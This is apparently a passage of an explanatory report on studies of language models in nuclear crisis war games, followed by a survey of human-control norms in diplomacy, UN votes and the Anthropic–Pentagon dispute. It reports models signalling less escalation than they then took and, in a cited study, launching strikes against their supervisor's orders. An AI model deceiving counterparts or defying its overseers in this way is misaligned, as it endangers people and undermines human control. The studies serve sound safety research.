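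Nuclear moves rarely made the other side retreat. Payne examined how opponents responded to 268 nuclear moves, counting any move at or above an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time. After moves at the level of a tactical strike or above, they de-escalated 18% of the time, although a separate count in his appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. Payne concludes that nuclear threats mostly provoked counter-escalation. But he gives no matching figure for conventional moves, so it is hard to tell whether nuclear threats were less effective than other pressure or whether these models seldom backed down from anything.

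The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle and high levels, most of its actions went further than it had signaled. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 partly so they could send such messages.

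### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Most ended earlier in an outright win, but if neither side had won by the deadline, the side holding more territory won. Claude behaved much the same in both kinds of game, but GPT-5.2 didn't. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in only 17% of its games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games.

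In one of these games, the side that controlled more territory at the end of turn 15 would win a mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using a nuclear weapon was "extremely dangerous" but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical strike on Claude and won.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of the rest of the scenario. Two of the four deadline scenarios also included a threat to the survival of the model's country or government, which none of the open-ended scenarios did. The mining game suggests that a deadline can matter without such a threat, but it is a single game and its winner took everything.

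Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. Rivera's experiment gives this some support, because the one model without this training escalated the most. If he is right, the restraint came less from the human writing the model was trained on than from the people hired to rate its answers, and a deadline could override it. But Claude and Gemini were readier to escalate even though their makers use similar methods, and nobody outside OpenAI can check Payne's explanation.

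### Rules that rewarded escalation

Payne's rules gave every model good reasons to escalate. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, and the wider the gap between the two actions, the more territory moved. A side that made a concession to a fighting opponent therefore immediately lost territory. A lead of five points won the game outright. The models didn't see the numerical value of each action, but they saw the territory balance every turn and could learn what worked.

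Payne compares this structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both hold back. But in the simulation, one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. The models could spare their armies by holding back, but no peace agreement counted as a good result for both. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both launched all-out attacks on the same turn. The models lost no points for killing civilians.

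Under another rule, threats against cities moved no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until a side had used a nuclear weapon. After that, they had their full effect. Payne wanted to preserve the distinction between threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them, but the rule also meant that a side could gain more by threatening cities once either side had used a nuclear weapon.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. Several warned that backing down would cost the country its allies or invite new challengers. The one about an imminent enemy strike said that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another said that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but that all options must be considered when the nation faces destruction. The profile of one of the two leaders called him unpredictable and dramatic, so when Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was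 a tool, it was partly following that profile. Each model played both leaders, though, and Payne found that the models' styles persisted. Accidents in the game only made the crisis worse, and the game reminded models of an opponent's worst deceptions for ten turns or more, while ordinary behaviour dropped out of the record after five.

The rules can't explain everything, because the same rules produced very different games. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis about keeping allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Claude threatened cities in nearly two-thirds of its games but never went on to all-out nuclear war, even though the rules would have rewarded escalating further. No people played under these rules, so the models can't be compared directly with humans. The human teams in Jacquelyn Schneider's war games launched nuclear attacks much less often, but their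 scenario and incentives were different.

Payne's tournament is therefore good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons when a game rewards it and that they don't treat the first nuclear strike as unthinkable. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

### Why single questions give a milder result

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models without having them compete. Two specialists in international relations wrote the benchmark's 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

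In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options together made up between 8% and 23% of a model's answers. The lowest share was for Baidu's ERNIE and the highest was for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

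This result is not directly comparable with nuclear use in 95% of games, although it looks far more restrained. Payne's 95% is the share of games in which either side reached the tactical level at least once, and an average game contained about 31 choices, two for each of its 15 or 16 turns. If each choice independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, which would look very cautious on any one question, the chance of at least one use in a game that long would still be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. Payne's models also went that high fairly rarely in any given turn. His appendix counts 28 such moves among more than 600 choices that were followed by another turn.

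The rest of the difference probably comes from the task. The benchmark has no score, no clock and no opponent who has just attacked, and its models advise a government on one decision instead of trying to win. "No escalation" is also an ordinary option that carries no penalty. In both studies, models threaten nuclear war much more readily than they wage it. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that keeps suggesting nuclear threats could make them seem normal to its users.

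The recommendations also depended on the country. Averaged over all models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They raised the nuclear share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and did not lower it significantly for any.

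Models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose "no escalation" most often, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

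Restraint in a crisis didn't predict support for arms control. Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control agreements in 69% of its answers, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56%. These figures may exaggerate how hostile the models are, because the only choices were to cooperate or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a few of these questions and reran them, the models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

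### The same decision in English and Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether a model's advice depends on the language used. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in a contest with Beta over a resource called "oranium". Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, Beta could not retaliate, and a nuclear launch won the game immediately. The first nine rounds were the same in every run, and the model advised Alpha only on the tenth and final round. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but never mentioned civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refuse to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike.

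Alpha was losing badly in one version, tied with Beta in another, and so far ahead in the third that it would win anyway. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

| Runs with a nuclear launch, English → Japanese | Alpha is losing | Tied | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
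| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most between English and Japanese, launching in 93% of English runs of the tied game but only 17% of Japanese ones. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, barely changed and launched in most runs whatever the language. Japanese seems to strengthen hesitation that a model already shows in English, but not to create it.

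A Japanese prompt might differ from the English one in some way the translator didn't notice, so Touchent ran another test to separate the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Touchent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the version in which Alpha is already winning, and added an instruction specifying which language the model should write its analysis in.

| Runs with a nuclear launch | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
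|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

When the prompt was in English, changing only the language of the analysis cut launches from 93% to 37%. Changing only the language of the prompt had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. So the language in which the model wrote out its reasons mattered more than the language of the prompt. Telling the model to think and write its analysis in English also raised launches from 40% to 93% of English runs of this version, so asking a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make it more careful.

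Sonnet's written reasons also differed by language. When Alpha was already winning, words about morality, human suffering or excessive force appeared in 80% of its Japanese answers and 43% of its English ones. Among the English answers, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 that contained such words and in 11 of the 17 that didn't. This can't prove that moral language caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasons and its decision together.

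Touchent suggests that the Japanese language preserves the memory of the atomic bombings. The prefix *hibaku* marks people and things exposed to radiation by the bombs, as in *hibakusha* (survivors) and the names for surviving pianos, streetcars and trees. A model trained on Japanese text might therefore associate nuclear weapons more with victims than with strategy.

This link is only a conjecture. No model gave Hiroshima as a reason for holding back. The city's Japanese name appears once in 8,646 written explanations, in a run of Gemini 3 Flash, which Japanese did not restrain. French also cut Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning, even though France has nuclear weapons and no comparable memory of nuclear attack. Japanese seems to have some effect of its own, because French hardly changed Sonnet's behaviour in the tied game and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French run. But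 that might be because Japanese training text contains less game theory than English text. Running the same game with a biological weapon would help test the conjecture. If Japanese reduced launches just as much, memories of the atomic bombings would be a less convincing explanation.

### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about models escalating conflicts is premature, because users can reduce the escalation without technical training. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each country's actions from −2 for peace moves to 60 for a nuclear attack. Then they changed either the instructions or the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

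| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes how it will balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to write about de-escalation, fewer than 50 words long, also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation had a much smaller effect, cutting the average by 8%.

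These are large effects for so little effort, but they come from ten runs of each variant on a single model, in the calmest of Rivera's three starting scenarios. Even with the most effective instruction, the countries ended the two weeks at a higher level of conflict than they started. Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training because they assumed it would be harder to restrain. Even if they were right, that wouldn't show that the same instructions would restrain a more capable model facing a deadline and certain defeat.

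Lowering the temperature makes a model stick more closely to its most likely answer, so it helps only when that answer is peaceful and the nuclear ones are flukes. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2's usual answer was to launch, so a lower temperature would probably change little. An instruction that makes a model less likely to escalate is also easy to replace with one that makes it more likely to. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected to win, and a real commander might tell it the same.

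### What the games show about real advice

All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and was the most reluctant player in Payne's tournament until it had a deadline. Because the same model can behave so differently depending on the test, no single figure from these studies measures how dangerous a model is.

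Whether models reproduce human restraint depends partly on which humans they are compared with. Payne's models, like many Americans surveyed about nuclear strikes, treated a limited strike as a tool to use when it worked. They showed much less restraint than governments have since 1945. Models do seem to have a barrier, but it lies near all-out war rather than at the first nuclear explosion. Payne suggests this may be because models have no fear, or because Cold War strategists wrote a great deal about tactical nuclear weapons as if they were usable. He adds that the human taboo may also be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet been bad enough to break it.

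In real use, a model would more likely summarise intelligence or draft a list of options than choose a move. It would work with particular documents and instructions, and several people would debate its output. None of the studies tested this arrangement. People could reject a reckless suggestion, but they could also start their discussion from a list that already makes a nuclear threat look routine.

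Some of the findings should still carry over. An officer who asks a model only once can't tell whether it would answer differently a second time. Asking several times and showing the officer every answer would at least reveal any disagreement. Deadlines are especially important because leaders would have very little time in a nuclear crisis, and a model that passed its tests without time pressure might behave differently under it. In intelligence work, a model asked what North Korea will do next may predict more nuclear threats than it would for another country in the same situation, and the analyst can't tell from the answer whether that reflects North Korean policy or the model's stereotype of it.

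The newest models in these studies were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Companies have since released more capable models, which could be more cautious or more willing to escalate. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models. Better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Greater general ability may therefore not fix the problem, but only new tests can show how the current models behave.

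## Human control as a norm in diplomacy and in AI companies

If a language model recommends a nuclear threat, most people assume that an officer or a president will decide whether to follow the advice. Diplomats call this expectation human control, and it is the closest thing to a widely shared norm on military AI. But governments mean different things by it, and they agree most readily on the version that restricts them least.

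### Three rules under one name

The narrowest version of the norm, which might be called the launch rule, requires a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The strike rule requires a person to decide on each use of lethal force. An advice rule would limit what software may propose to commanders, or how much commanders may rely on it.

| | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
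|---|---|---|
| Launch rule | A computer that fires nuclear weapons by itself | Software that interprets the warning data and recommends a response |
| Strike rule | A drone that picks a truck and attacks it without anyone's approval | An officer who approves hundreds of machine-picked targets a day |
| Advice rule | Software that nominates people as targets, or reliance on it without an independent check | Translation, maintenance and supply planning |

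The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, but only to restrict the rest, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. So even the ICRC does not ask for the strike rule in full. Under its proposal, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could stay legal even if nobody approves each shot.

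### Sixty seconds to approve

Suppose a program labels a building an enemy headquarters and gives a commander 60 seconds to approve an attack. She has the authority to refuse, but she has no analyst to question and too little time to check whether the program is using last month's pictures. Soldiers would say that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that the attack can't go ahead without her approval. If the attack goes ahead unless she objects, she is only "on the loop", and it could proceed because she was briefly distracted.

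In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at its radar. Britain's defence ministry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The crew had full authority over the launch but very little information with which to question the computer's classification.

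Human approval may prevent few mistaken attacks when reviewers have little time. In a hypothetical example, a program recommends 100 attacks, 10 of them wrongly. A reviewer with plenty of time catches eight of the mistakes, while one with 60 seconds per recommendation catches only one. Nine wrong attacks then go ahead instead of two, yet in both cases the records show that a person approved every attack.

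How often officers reject a program's recommendations would be more informative than whether someone reviews them. If a program gets 10 out of 100 recommendations wrong and officers approve 99, at least nine of those approvals are mistakes. An army could collect these figures, although it would need an independent check of which recommendations were wrong.

The time available to review each target also depends on staffing. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One person spending a minute on each could approve that many in less than 17 hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that adopts AI to save staff will be reluctant to add reviewers.

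A person has enough time to make a decision if she can find out the things that would change her mind. A minute may be enough for a sailor watching a missile approach her ship over open sea, because she has few facts to check and only one sensible response.

### Who has promised what about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such statement with the United States. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022 by promising to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. India told the United Nations in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls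 and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some pledge of this kind.

The difference between "the decision" and "informing and executing" matters in practice. Under the Biden–Xi statement, software could give a president a single recommended response, whereas under the 2022 wording one could at least ask whether people controlled the information. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because Perimeter left the launch to an officer in a bunker.

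None of these pledges comes with inspections, and inspectors would probably struggle to confirm compliance. The procedures are among the most secret in any government, and engineers could change the software after the visit. The pledges are believable mainly because few leaders want to give this decision away. For the same reason, they are weak evidence of restraint, since they require governments to give up little that they want.

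### Voting against a rule they claim to follow

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution calling for "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

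The United States, Britain and France thus voted against a principle they had announced themselves. They probably had several reasons. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), covers whole systems, whereas most pledges concern decisions. It also opens with the claim that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee they are not used, which no government that relies on deterrence accepts. And a resolution lets countries without nuclear weapons question how nuclear-armed states run theirs. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists this divide among the main limits on the resolution, along with great-power rivalry and uneven commitments.

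The vote therefore shows that these governments want to keep the norm as a promise they make and interpret themselves, not that they plan to automate launch. RSIS still considers the resolution a useful basis for further talks on the role people should have in these systems. The nuclear-armed states have been slow to join such talks when others convene them. All nine stayed away from the first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty, whose 75 members called on them in early December 2026 to ensure human control, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

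### Voluntary principles for everything else

For conventional war, the United States first tried a voluntary text, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It asks governments to train users not to trust AI output too much, build systems that people can switch off, and have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

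The declaration doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Its first draft, from February 2023, also contained the promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version, published that November, left it out. Including fewer commitments can make it easier to attract more supporters.

The REAIM ("responsible AI in the military domain") summits followed a similar path and then lost support. At The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At Seoul in 2024, a more detailed "blueprint" restored the nuclear promise, and about 60 governments endorsed it, but China declined. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

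The United Nations held its first meeting on AI in the military domain from 15 to 17 June 2026. It covered targeting and decision-support systems, which the talks on autonomous weapons mostly leave out. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the options ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement, which is the problem of the 60-second approval. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. The advice rule, which would matter most for the way armies use AI today, is therefore still little more than a set of proposals.

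### The votes on autonomous weapons

The strike rule has received much more attention. After a UN committee passed the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Support has stayed high since then.

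| UN vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Military AI in general, November 2025 (committee) | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The countries voting against have changed, which the totals do not show. In 2023 the four opponents were Belarus, India, Mali and Russia, as Common Dreams reports, and the United States voted in favour. In October 2026 the United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

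The United States changed its position partly because the text was stronger. The 2023 resolution affirmed that these weapons must comply with the laws of war, while the 2026 one called for negotiations. But that can't be the whole explanation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* shows that Washington also voted in November 2025 against the general resolution on military AI, which led only to the informal June meeting. Within about three years, the United States had moved from sponsoring voluntary principles to avoiding discussion of military AI.

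### Geneva, November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. Supporters of a treaty arrived in November 2026 with a draft. That March, according to Al-Monitor (2026), the experts' text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. On 4 September the expert group agreed by consensus on the elements of a future instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

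The phrase "context appropriate" made agreement easier, since a missile battery at sea and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. But it would also let each army decide for itself that 60 seconds was appropriate. Some delegations wanted a consequence for failing to meet the standard. One argued that countries should prohibit any system that doesn't allow meaningful or context-appropriate control, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

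Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States offered a five-year process to write optional guidelines. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia held up the first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported.

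Early on 21 November, delegates agreed to two more years of work. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some rejected the word "negotiate", so governments will "develop" or "elaborate" an instrument instead. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) says the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

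The members had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but any one of them can still block a binding text in 2028, so the deal postpones the main disagreement. States that lose patience could take the draft to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, as happened with the nuclear ban treaty. The result would probably be a clear rule that the United States, Russia and Israel ignore, as the great powers stayed out of the landmine treaty.

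### What each side says

American officials argue that existing law governs autonomous weapons and that better software could spare civilians by recognising a school bus that a tired soldier would miss. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement when she decides where to send a weapon and under what conditions, so the policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require approval of each target. Ukraine's defence ministry seems to apply the same reasoning to its drones.

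Russia also says that existing law is enough. It accepts that people should keep control but wants each state to decide how, which would leave other governments with no standard to hold Russia to. Its opposition at the June meeting and its quarrel over the Geneva agenda suggest that it doesn't want discussions to progress at all.

China's position is less clear. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations said that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its description covered only lethal systems that work without any human involvement, kill indiscriminately, learn beyond what people expected and can't be stopped once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban and give up very little.

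The ICRC makes a moral case that doesn't depend on how well the machines work. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is not "something that you can fix with better technology". She added that a commander, unlike a machine, can answer for an unlawful attack. But the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also argues that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where. Engineers could in principle reduce that uncertainty, so the American reply about better software answers this argument but not the moral one.

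Campaigners add that the weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of them, unlike nuclear weapons. This ought to worry the military powers too. A treaty could make components harder to buy even if, as those powers may object, criminals won't obey it. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued more bluntly for speed, saying "Diplomats are very slow" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

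The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because they disagree about whether the weapons exist. The ICRC says they already do, while experts told the German news agency DPA before the conference that there was no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Both can be right, because a definition that covers any weapon that selects its target includes much more than one limited to machines that need no person at any stage.

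### The Pope and the Nobel laureates

Religious leaders and scientists have tried to supply the moral pressure that the talks lack. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. Clarke summarises it as a call to regulate AI so that it protects human dignity and promotes a just peace, and a warning against leaving the main decisions to the technology elite. The Pope also backed a quick start to binding rules in Geneva.

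In July more than 200 people met at the papal summer residence, among them Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their statement, the Rome Declaration, says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Governments would have to agree on what counts as reckless, which could be hard because nuclear-armed states would presumably say their own integration was careful.

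The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls on nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, extend the time for decisions, give up launch on warning, and review their forces for weaknesses that AI could exploit. These measures may do more for human control than the declaration's more quotable passages. A president with hours instead of minutes to decide could question a machine's recommendation.

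It goes further in rejecting the belief that lasting security can rest on "the permanent threat of mutual destruction". This is an objection to nuclear deterrence itself and, by extension, to plans that copy it for frontier AI. Anyone who shares Ramsey's moral objection will agree, but a government that relies on deterrence could accept longer decision times and still refuse to sign a text that describes its whole policy as mistaken. The 2025 resolution on nuclear command had the same difficulty.

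The organisers could reasonably answer that a narrow text would make nuclear weapons look acceptable as long as a person fires them. The choice is between a rule that nuclear-armed states might adopt soon and a stigma that would take much longer to build. Clarke reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules.

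### Company limits and the Pentagon

AI companies can refuse to let armed forces use their models in certain ways, which gives them an influence that rifle makers rarely had. But they have mostly loosened their limits. After employees protested its work on Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024.

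Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts, and Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that current AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. He offered to help the department make such systems more reliable.

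The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Both sides therefore claimed to accept some form of human control, but disagreed over who may define it and whether a supplier may enforce it.

When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stand, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

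A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service. A supplier that could withdraw its software in the middle of a war would also endanger the soldiers who relied on it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that any firm may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that the department was free to buy from someone else. That reply supports Anthropic's refusal, but it doesn't justify a company accepting a contract and then trying to supervise individual operations.

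OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Under the wording OpenAI published, the Pentagon won't use the company's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, which makes it harder to put them inside a weapon. But the Pentagon can change its own policy, so the contract's limit on weapons could weaken without either party breaking the contract.

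Neither company's limits would have kept AI out of targeting. The Iran war began the day after the deadline, and Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used Claude in it. A model that helps staff list and rank targets is not a fully autonomous weapon, so this use falls under the advice rule, which Anthropic had not tried to impose. Amodei's argument about reliability would also stop applying once the software improved, and Rosert and Sauer warned of the same problem in the campaigners' case against killer robots.

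A company that refuses to allow a military use of its AI can delay that use only until a competitor agrees to it. A limit shared by all the leading companies would be harder to get around. Some employees seem to want shared limits, since several hundred at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. However, the Pentagon's response showed every supplier that refusing could hurt its business.

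### A channel for accidents

The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is for communicating about AI incidents and doesn't require human control. If a Chinese drone strayed and fired on an American ship, Beijing could use the channel to say that nobody had ordered the attack, provided that it covers military systems. The Moscow–Washington hotline served a similar purpose.

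A message only helps if someone answers and believes it. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington would also have reason to suspect that a claim of software error was an excuse for a deliberate attack. Shared records of how a system behaved would make the claim easier to check, but armed forces guard those records closely. The launch and strike rules could help a little, because if both governments expect a person to authorise every attack, a government whose system attacks by accident has to explain and correct the breach and can't simply blame the software.

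### How strong is the norm?

The signs that distinguish a strong norm from a weak one give quite different results for nuclear launch and for other uses of force.

| Sign | A person decides on nuclear launch | A person controls other lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Violators' words | No government is known to have automated the decision fully | Governments that automate more still insist that people decide |
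| Violators' friends | No test yet | France, Germany and Italy want a timetable for binding rules, while Britain declined to back a treaty |
| Other states | None has announced an automated launch system | More armies are buying drones that find their own targets |
| States that reject a binding rule | Several promise the same thing voluntarily | The United States keeps a looser policy of its own |
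| Military planning | AI is entering warning and analysis | Commanders praise AI for its speed |
| Hard cases | The Soviet Union automated part of the process | Autonomy helps most when jamming cuts the link to a pilot |

The launch rule looks strong, mostly because governments have little desire to break it. It is weakest on the software used around the decision, which a state could set up so that a president formally makes the choice but has nothing to base it on.

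Many governments have voted for the strike rule, but their budgets support it much less. Their insistence that humans remain in charge is a good sign, since it shows that they expect criticism if they say otherwise. But it is easy to say as long as nobody asks how much time the human had. Ukraine, the most telling case, voted for the first UN resolution in 2023 and has since turned to grid-hunting drones. Russian jamming had made piloted drones less useful, and Ukraine was fighting for its survival and needed a weapon that still worked.
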